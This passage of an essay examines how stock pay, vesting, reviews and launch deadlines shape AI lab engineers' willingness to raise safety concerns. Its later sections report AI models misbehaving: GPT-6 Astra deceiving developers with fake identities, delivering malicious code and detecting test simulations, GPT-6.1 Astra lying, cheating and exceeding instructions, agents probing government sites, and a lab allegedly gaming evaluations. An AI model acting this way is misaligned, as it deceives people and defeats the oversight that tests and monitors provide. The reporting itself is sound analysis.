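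Real complaints about workplace safety provide better evidence on dismissal. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. This suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

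Of these studies, this one comes closest to demonstrating the silence effect in safety. More people reported hazards when higher unemployment benefits gave them less to lose, even though the hazards themselves may not have changed. But unemployment benefits would make little difference to an engineer with $3 million in unvested stock, and the study does not measure how people respond to losing equity. It supports the general claim that more people stay quiet when being fired would cost them more, and unvested stock raises that cost.

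### Shareholders who would lose from a disaster

Stock could instead encourage warnings, because shareholders lose money if the company has a disaster. Suppose the fault the engineer could report has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that halves the share price, and the company would prevent the scandal if it heeded her. A successful warning then saves her an expected 5% of the value of her shares, which cancels the 5% fall from the delay. If the scandal is more likely or more damaging, her shares give her a reason to speak. She still has to weigh this against the $300,000 she expects to lose from possible dismissal.

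Hannes argues in *Reverse Monitoring* that companies give stock to ordinary staff because it makes them watch one another and their bosses. An engineer with $100,000 of options in a $10 billion company would have to add $100 million to its value to gain $1,000, so the options give her little reason to work harder. But a colleague could do enormous damage by leaking trade secrets, and the engineer can often notice this with almost no effort.

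*Worker Responses to Shirking Under Shared Capitalism* (Freeman, Kruse and Blasi, 2008) supports part of the argument with a survey of 41,206 employees at 14 companies that offered profit-sharing, stock or similar group pay. Employees with more of this pay were generally more willing to act against a colleague who wasn't working properly. At one company that introduced a new profit-sharing plan between two surveys, the share of employees who said they were very likely to confront such a colleague rose from 42% to 55%. The evidence was weaker for stock ownership, which no longer predicted action after controlling for other kinds of pay and working conditions. However, employees who had received options in the past year were more willing to act.

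A lazy colleague costs shareholders money, so employees who own stock gain when someone complains. They might be less willing to report a problem with a profitable product. Hannes accepts that stock can lead people to ignore accounting fraud while the fraud is raising the share price. Hamdani and Kraakman (2007), in *Rewarding Outside Directors*, argue that equity pay cannot replace a properly designed system that rewards company directors for vigilance.

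The argument also depends on the engineer still owning her shares when the harm happens. If she plans to sell next year and the fault is unlikely to cause trouble for three years, she bears the cost of a delay now, while the losses from a disaster fall on a later shareholder. Hannes proposes making people hold stock for longer and taking back profits that came from fraud. This would give the engineer more reason to think about the future, but also put more of her money at risk if a warning lowers the share price.

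Limited liability weakens her incentive further, because shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay for damage beyond that. If a company worth $200 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, its shareholders lose at most a fifth of that amount, and the engineer loses at most her own $5 million. Shareholders have even less reason for caution when a company is close to bankruptcy, because they have little left to lose and may gain a great deal if a risky launch succeeds.

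Some harm never lowers the share price, because nobody traces it to the company or the law does not make the company pay. Long-term shareholders have good reason to warn about a fault that would soon and visibly ruin the company, but much less reason to warn about one that would harm outsiders and that the company would probably survive.

### Chief executives' options and product recalls

Options limit their holder's losses even more than shares do. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a hurried launch is equally likely to raise the price to $130 or lower it to $70. A shareholder gains nothing on average. Someone with an option to buy at $100 gains $30 if the launch succeeds and loses only the option if it fails, for an average payoff of $15.

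Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, argue that stock options make chief executives less cautious and lead to more product safety problems. They studied companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and measured the share of each chief executive's pay that came from options over two years. Public Citizen reports that companies with more option pay were more likely to recall a product and had more recalls. The link was weaker for founders and longer-serving chief executives, according to a summary from NC State.

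This is evidence about the effort effect, since a chief executive can cut the testing budget or bring a launch forward without anyone hiding a concern. It is also only a correlation. Boards may grant more options at companies that launch many new products, and new products may need more recalls however the chief executive is paid. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because a careful company may recall a faulty product that a careless one would leave on sale.

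The study does not cover restricted stock, whose value falls along with the share price, so it offers little evidence about engineers whose equity is mostly restricted stock. Its relevance to an AI lab depends partly on which kind of equity the lab grants.

### Futility and fear of the boss

People also keep quiet when they own no stock. In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can become normal across an organisation. Managers who fear criticism, or who assume that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy, tend to make decisions without asking for other views. Their staff conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, and new employees learn this from colleagues.

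James Detert and Amy Edmondson described some of the unspoken rules in 2011. Many employees believe they should not criticise a project their boss helped to create, raise a problem without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also expect speaking up to damage their careers. The engineer would break several of these rules by reporting four odd runs in 200 a week before her manager's launch. People can carry such beliefs from one job to another, so they may not speak up straight away, even to a tolerant new boss.

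Employees have similar doubts about going to the authorities. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that people hesitate because they are unsure whether regulators will investigate and because they fear retaliation.

The comparison can show when stock keeps an engineer quiet and when these other pressures would be enough on their own. Suppose she would pay $1 million to have the company act and $20,000 to avoid the social consequences of speaking up. With a 20% chance of being heeded, speaking up is worth $200,000 to her. She would speak up if she had no equity, but her shares raise the total cost to $370,000, so she keeps quiet. If the chance is only 1%, speaking up is worth $10,000. She keeps quiet even without equity, so changing her pay would not help.

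Putting a monetary value on conscience is a simplification, and experimental findings differ on how misleading it is. NC State (2015) describes research by Taylor suggesting that an offer of money can turn reporting into an economic decision, so that a small reward discourages people from reporting. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewards increased reporting in a laboratory without substantially displacing other motives. They also found that expecting to be judged by others could either raise or lower reporting. An engineer whose colleagues admire her for speaking up may therefore benefit socially from reporting.

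Fear of the boss and fear of losing stock reinforce each other, because unvested stock deters the engineer from speaking up only if doing so puts her job at risk. If her manager welcomed bad news, speaking up might add only one percentage point to her chance of dismissal. Her expected loss of unvested stock would fall from $300,000 to $30,000, and the total cost of speaking up would fall to $100,000. She would then report the four bad runs, even though her shares and her 20% chance of being heeded were unchanged.

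## How do AI labs pay, review and promote their engineers?

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). At that rate, an average employee would take a little over three years to receive $5 million in shares, the invented figure used for the engineer in the last examples. A holding of that size gives one engineer almost no reason to rush a particular launch, because she owns so little of the company, but it is a lot of money to lose. Reviews, promotions and new grants reward her own work much more directly.

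### Stock pay at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Many OpenAI jobs have starting salaries of just over $200,000, so stock is by far the larger part of an average employee's pay. Fore puts the $1.5 million average stock award at about six times what Google paid in stock around the time it went public, after adjusting for inflation. A few very large awards can raise an average substantially, though, so a typical OpenAI employee may receive much less. OpenAI also gave one-off bonuses in August 2025.

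Anthropic's pay is of the same order. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates from the company's filings that it spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month. That is nearly $1.3 million a year. OpenAI's average covers only stock, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

Neither average includes gains in the share price after a grant, which can leave an engineer who joined early with far more at stake than the amount in her original contract. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). By November it was selling shares to the public at $83 each, which valued its 13.4 billion shares at about $1.1 trillion. Unvested stock worth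 $1 million at the February valuation would have been worth about $3.2 million at the November one, ignoring any dilution from new shares. If a rival then offered the employee a new $1 million grant, it would replace less than a third of what she gave up by leaving.

Competition for staff reduces the pressure to stay silent, because an engineer who loses her job can find another well-paid one. In 2025 Meta recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left after a year, according to Kabir. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so leaving early probably meant giving up most of the money. The departure shows that a huge sum doesn't always keep someone in place, though it doesn't show how freely the researcher spoke while at Meta. But an engineer fired for raising an alarm might get worse offers from rival labs than one who left on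 good terms.

### Why OpenAI ended its vesting cliff

In December 2025 OpenAI told employees that new hires would no longer have to work for six months before any of their equity vested. It had already halved the period that April from 12 months, the industry standard, and xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI said it wanted to encourage new employees to "take risks without fear of being let go" before they received any equity.

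OpenAI's managers evidently believed that the threat of losing equity changes how people behave. The risks they wanted employees to take were probably ambitious projects, but telling a manager that a model isn't ready is also a risk. Nusca attributes the removal of the vesting cliff to competition for talent, which would be reason enough even if nobody at the company had thought about safety concerns.

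Ending the one-year vesting cliff only partly protects new employees. Suppose an engineer joins with $6 million of stock that vests over four years, or $125,000 a month, and the company fires her after 11 months. With the cliff, she loses all $6 million. With monthly vesting and no cliff, she keeps $1.375 million and loses $4.625 million. If speaking up raises her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, ending the cliff cuts her expected loss from speaking up from $600,000 to $462,500. An engineer in her third year gains nothing from the change because she has already passed the cliff.

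A vesting cliff also affects when people raise concerns. A new hire who finds a fault a week before her first stock vests has a strong reason to wait until then to report it, and the launch may be only a week away. Without a cliff, no single vesting date would give her as strong a reason to wait.

### Anthropic's awards and limits on selling

Anthropic grants stock options and restricted stock units. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, each received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million units in February 2026, and another 537,000 units in July. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, explains that the units pay out in quarterly instalments over several years once the company is public, as long as the Amodeis still work there. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) describes the same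 two conditions. Neither condition depends on a launch or on safety.

Tying the units to the offering gave their holders an interest in it going ahead. Until Anthropic's shares began trading, a serious safety problem could have delayed both the offering and the Amodeis' units. Since November 2026, the only remaining condition has been that they stay at the company.

Anthropic's seven founders all receive equal pay, which Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, called unusual. She told Gerut that such arrangements usually change as awards vest and pay becomes more closely tied to each person's position. While the policy lasts, a founder can't earn a bigger award than the others by pushing a product through over their objections. The founders still share an interest in the company's value because each owns between 1.4% and 1.5% of it, though they have pledged to give most of that away. Their equal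 pay is weak evidence of how Anthropic pays its engineers.

Anthropic employees other than the founders also receive Class E shares. These carry votes on a few matters but no right to money, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that anyone who joins a competitor loses these shares. Under this rule, an engineer who leaves for a rival in protest therefore loses a small say in the company but no money.

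Restrictions on selling affect her finances more. Current and former directors, staff and consultants could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. A cap limited those sales to 10% of the group's restricted holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that other restricted shares become saleable in batches, starting on 15 December 2026 and continuing over the following year.

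If the cap applied evenly, an engineer with $5 million in stock could have sold at most $500,000 on the first day. For months afterwards, she would have remained exposed to a fall in the share price, even on fully vested stock. In the experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman, managers with restricted stock were less willing to report wrongdoing unless they could expect a large reward for reporting it. But the restriction also gives her a reason to prevent faults in a new model, because she would still own most of her shares if one became public within a few months.

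In July 2026, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic was also discussing a requirement for all staff to sell their shares through plans that set the dates and amounts in advance, according to a Chinese-language summary by 董, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Anthropic had not made a decision at that point. Only 13% of companies in the S&P 100 index require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans.

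A preset plan would stop an engineer from selling her shares when she discovers a fault, so she would bear any loss that her warning caused. It could also make faults easier to discover. Part of Anthropic's reported motive was to keep sharing information freely inside the company without exposing staff to accusations of insider trading. If a company restricted information instead, fewer people would be able to notice faults.

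Some employees' charitable plans also depend on the share price. Anthropic matches employees' donations at up to three to one (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so a fall in the price could cost an employee's chosen causes more than it costs her.

### Elon Musk's milestones

SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, pays its chief executive, Elon Musk, when the company reaches particular market values. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed for its share offering, describes two awards of restricted shares.

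SpaceX granted the larger award, of 1 billion shares, in January 2026. The award has 15 equal parts, each with a market value that the company must reach, from $500 billion for the first to $7.5 trillion for the last. No part vests until SpaceX has also established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.

The smaller award began at xAI in November 2025. After the merger, it entitled Musk to 0.2% of SpaceX for each of 12 valuation milestones, with no other targets. He had already earned 25.2 million shares for the first milestone. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the award, including those shares, and replaced it with 302 million restricted shares. Musk earns these only if SpaceX reaches the required market values and has data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

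Since 25.2 million shares were 0.2% of the company, each part of the Mars award is about 0.53%, or about $10.6 billion at a market value of $2 trillion. Musk can't collect any of it until the colony exists, so a milestone reached this year pays him nothing yet, and a quick rise in the share price is worth less to him than it would appear from the headline figures. He also has to remain at SpaceX until its board certifies that he has met the conditions. If the colony already existed, he would collect the $10.6 billion as soon as the company's value passed $2 trillion, and nothing if it stopped just below. The incentive would then be strongest when the target was close, as with a deadline bonus.

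Neither award includes a safety condition. A dangerous model would reduce Musk's chances only if it lowered the company's market value or got in the way of the engineering goals.

The heads of three AI labs therefore have very different financial interests.

| Person | Salary | Equity in the company | Conditions on further awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | $76,001 in 2024 | None, as of February 2026 | No award reported |
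| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $1.4 million since July 2026 | About 1.4% to 1.5% | Staying at the company |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | $54,080 in 2025 | A large existing stake | Market value, an engineering goal and staying |

These differences make it hard to generalise about what lab leaders gain from a launch. Altman owns no shares that would rise in value if a model succeeded, though he may still want it to succeed for other reasons.

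Musk's awards don't apply to xAI's engineers, but he has had the main say over the pay of SpaceX's other executives. The chief financial officer earns 371,125 options for every $10 billion of adjusted profit between 2025 and 2029. Incentives like these can reach engineers if each manager rewards subordinates for the results that determine the manager's own pay. SpaceX's account of its pay covers only three executives, so it doesn't show whether this happens at xAI.

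SpaceX also lets employees choose to take part of their pay in stock. Engineers can take more shares if they are confident in the company, or more cash if they are worried and want to limit their exposure. If a study found that SpaceX employees with more stock raised fewer concerns, the reason could be that people with few concerns had chosen the stock, rather than that the stock had kept them quiet.

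### How much one employee gains from a shortcut

Company stock rewards employees for raising the value of the whole company, but an ordinary employee owns very little of the company. A $1.5 million holding in a company worth $830 billion, the valuation reported for OpenAI in February 2026, is about 0.00018% of it. If an engineer with that holding skips a week of tests and the earlier launch adds $100 million to the company's value, her shares gain about $180.

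A $10,000 bonus for launching on time would give her a much stronger reason to hurry than her shares do. The launch would have to add about $5.5 billion to the company's value for her shares to gain $10,000.

The calculation differs for people with larger stakes. When SpaceX went public at a value of $1.77 trillion, about 400 current and former employees each had holdings worth more than $100 million, according to Fortune (2026). The table compares one such holding with those of an average OpenAI employee and an Anthropic founder, valuing the founder's shares at the offer price of $83.

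| Holder | Share of the company | Gain if it adds $100 million in value | Loss if its shares fall 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee with $1.5 million | 0.00018% | $180 | $75,000 |
| SpaceX employee with $100 million | 0.0056% | $5,650 | $5 million |
| Anthropic founder | 1.4% | $1.4 million | About $960 million |

Equity acts as a powerful production bonus for a founder, but it is too weak an incentive to explain why an ordinary engineer would skip a test. This is consistent with the European survey, in which profit-sharing was not associated with more injuries.

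The same small share also weakens the argument that shareholders will speak up to prevent a disaster. Suppose the engineer's warning would save the company $10 billion. Her shares would be worth about $18,000 more than if she had kept quiet. But if all $1.5 million of her stock is unvested and speaking up raises her chance of being fired by ten percentage points, she expects to lose $150,000.

But equity may affect how she treats her colleagues' work. If 100 of them each take a shortcut worth $100 million, she gains $18,000 without doing anything herself, which gives her a small reason not to object. Equity also gives the whole team an interest in launching quickly, which could make them less patient with anyone who delays the launch.

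### Promotion and new stock grants

Stock rewards individual work much more strongly when managers decide who receives it. Suppose a good review adds 10%, or $150,000, to an engineer's next grant of $1.5 million. She would have to raise the company's value by 10%, or $83 billion, to gain as much from the shares she already owns.

Companies do use stock in this way, at least for senior people. In October 2025 SpaceX gave its president, Gwynne Shotwell, options that it valued at $76.8 million, partly to reward her individual performance. Similarly, the pay consultant who commented on Anthropic's founders said that equal awards tend to give way to awards based on position. Such awards give people a reason to compete for promotion.

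Whether this harms safety depends on what earns a good review. Share offering documents are little help because they describe executive pay. Anthropic's pay tables omit even five of its seven founders. Internal reviews and promotion records show whether a manager favored an engineer who shipped a model on time or one who delayed it, but companies have little reason to publish them.

Performance reviews may undervalue safety work whatever the written criteria are, because reviewers can see a launch but not a disaster that careful testing prevented. Even a reviewer who values safety may give credit only for confirmed faults. Suppose one thorough investigation in five uncovers a real fault, and an engineer completes five before her review. She has about a one in three chance of finding nothing, however well she worked. A colleague who spent the same time on a feature will almost certainly have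 something to present.

The reviewer could avoid this by judging the quality of the investigations, but that takes time, expertise and a reviewer who doesn't mind the delay. A manager whose own promotion depends on the same launch has a conflict of interest when judging whether the engineer was right to delay it.

The prospect of promotion can keep an engineer quiet even when she isn't afraid of being fired. In the example at the end of the last section, reporting the four bad runs was worth $200,000 to the engineer and cost her only $100,000 because her manager welcomed bad news, so she spoke up. Now suppose a promotion would be worth $1 million to her over the next few years, and the decision is made by a committee that mainly counts launches rather than by her manager. If reporting lowers her chance of promotion by 15 percentage points, it costs her another $150,000. The total cost is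 then $250,000, so she keeps quiet even though her manager still welcomes bad news.

Rival employers also judge engineers' work. Fortune quotes Aline Lerner, who founded an interview-coaching company, as telling Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars on preparation can raise someone's salary by $200,000. Raises that large give engineers a reason to choose work that will impress other employers. They can name a model they helped to launch, but they often can't describe a fault that stopped a launch because their employer will want to keep it confidential.

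Full-time safety staff are in a better position, since nobody expects them to launch products. This is supported by Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, in which a specialist's reputation depends only on the specialised task. But these staff may gain more from some kinds of safety work than others. They can build a good paper and a good case for promotion on a striking example of a model deceiving its users, but not on months of routine checks that find nothing. If reviewers reward discoveries, safety staff have a reason to look for surprising behaviour and neglect dull tests that a launch decision may depend on.

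Promotion rates alone would not show how much a particular lab penalises safety work. If engineers on launch teams are promoted faster than those who test models, the lab may be rewarding launches, but it may also have assigned its strongest engineers to those teams, or the teams may have grown faster and needed more managers. A better comparison would follow engineers of the same grade and with similar earlier ratings after a reorganisation had moved some of them to safety work for reasons unrelated to their ability. If the engineers who moved then waited longer for promotion or received smaller equity grants than those who stayed, the lab's reviews would be penalising safety work, regardless of its written criteria.

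## Have launch deadlines cut safety work short at AI labs?

OpenAI employees have complained of rushing safety tests to meet a launch date, but in September 2026 the company cancelled a launch after its researchers raised concerns. It is hard to tell whether anyone's bonus or promotion influenced either outcome.

### What staff said in 2024

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees had felt pressure to rush safety tests of GPT-4o so that the company could launch it on the planned date that May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. These accounts could both be true, because a team can run every test on its list and still have no time to look into a strange result, such as four bad runs in 200.

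Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned the week GPT-4o launched. He wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike was criticizing several years of OpenAI's priorities, so his statement is not direct evidence about how GPT-4o was tested.

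Similar worries had appeared that March in a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, writes that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts for the report, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person said a lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another feared that their lab could not contain a system it expected to build soon. None of the four companies immediately responded to TIME's request for comment.

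The report doesn't name the employees or their labs, which protects them but prevents anyone from checking what they said. People who agree to such interviews may also be more worried than their colleagues. The report's most specific claim about testing came from an expert with direct knowledge of one lab, who believed the lab was gaming its evaluations. Perrigo explains that a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass them. A lab could do this and still spend months on testing, so a long test period doesn't guarantee a good test.

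### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers much less time to test new models than it had given them for earlier ones. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is a reasonable explanation for some of the lost time. If software can run 200 trials in a day instead of two weeks, a lab can shorten its schedule without running fewer trials.

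Automation helps less once a test produces an odd result. An engineer still has to read the runs that produced it, think of possible causes, change the test and run it again. If the lab shortens the schedule to match the speed of the software, she loses the time for this work, even though the lab completes as many trials as before.

Labs also released some models in 2025 without first publishing their safety documents. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's risks and the tests it ran. The company said the model was not advanced enough to need one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before publishing the equivalent document, and described the early version as experimental.

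A lab can test a model thoroughly before launch and still publish the results late. Suppose one lab tests a model for six weeks, launches it on 1 June and publishes the results on 1 July. Outsiders can't check its work for a month, but the lab knew the results when it decided to launch. Another lab that tests for three days and publishes a polished document on launch day would look more responsible, even though it knows less about its model.

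A deadline bonus could both delay documents and cut testing short, but a conscientious engineer would probably let the documents slip first. She can write them after the launch, whereas testing done then is too late to stop the launch. Late documents may therefore be an early sign that a team is short of time but still protecting its tests.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's releases in 2026 are better documented. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was holding back its next major model because of the model's hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had put the model in the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This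 classification required stronger safeguards, so the extra testing affected how OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the report of the slowdown. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore due no more than two months after GPT-6 Astra. A lab can begin testing one model before it launches another, but a schedule like this leaves little time to fix problems found in testing.

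The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published test results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, after the model's launch. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code, and it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. Longer testing before the launch might have revealed this behaviour. But OpenAI may already have known about similar behaviour and judged its safeguards good enough, in which case more time would have made no difference.

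On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, because of concerns "voiced by its researchers" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jackson reports that the model did badly in alignment tests, deceiving people more readily than earlier models and going beyond its instructions more often to finish a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

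This is the clearest recent case of a safety concern taking priority over a launch date at an AI lab. The planned release was at most five weeks away, and a reward for meeting a deadline has the strongest influence when the date is close. OpenAI was also due to hold its annual developer conference the next day. Jackson expected the timing to hurt the company and reported that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

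Cancelling GPT-6.1 was a smaller loss than it sounds, because OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Staff who had worked on GPT-6.1 could still hope to see much of their work released. The evidence against the model was also unusually strong. A researcher with poor scores across a set of alignment tests can make a case much more easily than one with four odd runs in 200.

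### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed training during 2026, before the models involved had reached a launch.

| Company | Dates | What it stopped | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced in August | Some training | Its AI's attack on the startup Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Announced in late September | Training of its most capable models | AI agents exceeding their instructions |
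| Anthropic | November to January, at least six weeks | The start of training for its next model | Time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It set no date for this, so staff had no fixed deadline to meet, but OpenAI itself would judge when the condition was met.

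According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has since added two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before its release. The earlier review could matter more to a worried engineer. If she finds a fault while the model is still in research, a delay may set back her team's uncertain schedule by a few weeks, but a delay a week before launch could cost them a bonus.

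The company also wants to change when staff write safety documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, a late document would delay the run. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation.

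No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Dario Amodei said the company wanted more time to secure its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and to improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he was willing to extend the delay if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research to make later models more capable.

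*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. One commenter questioned how much Anthropic was giving up, wondering if it had just finished a round of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. Another replied that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

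Even if the delay was costly, it is weaker evidence about launch deadlines than the GPT-6.1 decision, because Anthropic postponed the start of training, when any launch was probably months away and nobody was close to earning a reward for it. The release of the first version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is more relevant. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. But Claude was Anthropic's first product, so the company had no customers to lose while it waited.

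### Can staff move a date, or only executives?

Researchers' concerns contributed to the GPT-6.1 decision, so OpenAI's staff can at least influence a launch. This is weaker evidence about ordinary engineers, because Jain is head of safety systems. Her job is to find such problems, and she has the standing to bring bad test results to the people in charge. An engineer on the launch team would have to go against their manager's plans. It is also unclear from the reports whether the researchers could have stopped the launch if OpenAI's executives had wanted to go ahead.

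Anthropic's delay is mainly evidence about executives. Amodei presented it as a company decision to adopt a higher standard and did not describe any employee who had asked for it. Many of its employees did favour a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). But signing alongside the chief executive takes less courage than objecting to his launch date, and the signatories did not ask any lab to change its own schedule.

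Staff can also put pressure on executives by leaving. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman discussed a joint pause with rival labs at a company meeting in September, after employees had resigned and former researchers had issued widely shared warnings. OpenAI had also disclosed security problems around that time, so the resignations may not have been decisive. Resignations also weaken safety efforts within a lab, because people who leave, whatever their reasons, can no longer argue against a launch from inside. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its former head of safety systems.

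The best evidence that staff have formal power is a procedure OpenAI announced after its first pause. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must stop the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune (2026).

Under OpenAI's procedure, work stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is false, whereas the engineer with four bad runs has to persuade her managers that the fault is real, and the launch goes ahead if she fails. The procedure also protects the person who stops the work, because she is following a rule and doesn't have to choose between her judgment and her team's schedule. However, it covers training runs and evaluations and starts with an automated alert, so an engineer's private doubt about a launch would not trigger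 it.

Labs are also more likely to publicise a launch they delayed than a warning they overruled. If ten engineers ask for a delay and one succeeds, outsiders may hear only about that delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism after Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work that summer, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

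### Pressure from rivals and pressure from pay

A lab can rush its tests even if it pays every employee a flat salary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom on safety. He considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up about half of a three-month lead. Jackson thinks the temptation to rush is greatest for companies that are behind, such as Google, Meta and xAI, because a rival's delay gives them a chance to catch up.

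A safety framework quoted by Axios warns that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. Executives can use this argument to justify not stopping. It may be true, but an engineer who hears it from her manager will find it hard to answer because it applies equally to every launch.

Competition can favour caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This resembles the case in Bénabou and Tirole's model where workers differ in how much they care about the unmeasured task, and competition for them does no harm. Amodei has an interest in this account, though he agrees that there is also a race to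 the bottom.

If rivals are the main source of pressure, the labs could reduce it by slowing down together. On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz cautioned that the four had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. Even a firm agreement between them would not change launch bonuses or promotion reviews inside each lab.

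None of these accounts connects a shortened test to anyone's bonus, equity or promotion. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone AI's chief executive, came closest when he told Perrigo that some lab employees were deeply concerned about how "the incentives for management translate into key decisions". He didn't say whether those incentives were personal pay or the company's need to keep up with its rivals. Harris also said that many of the people who confided in his team expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public, a motive for silence that had nothing to do with money.

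A lab could use its own records to distinguish pressure from competition from pressure from pay. If every team shortens its tests after a rival announces a model, competition is the likely cause. If people on the same launch approve results faster when their own promotion review is approaching, pay is a more likely cause. Fixing the competition problem would need an agreement between companies or a law, while the lab could fix the pay problem by itself.

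*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on news of the delay, so employees with stock did not lose money that day from the company's caution. This is a small piece of evidence about equity, and investors may react differently to an engineer's warning, which reveals a fault, than to a voluntary delay by a company that says nothing has gone wrong. Jackson saw signs in September that talk of safety problems was putting investors off.

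## Have AI lab employees held back their concerns?

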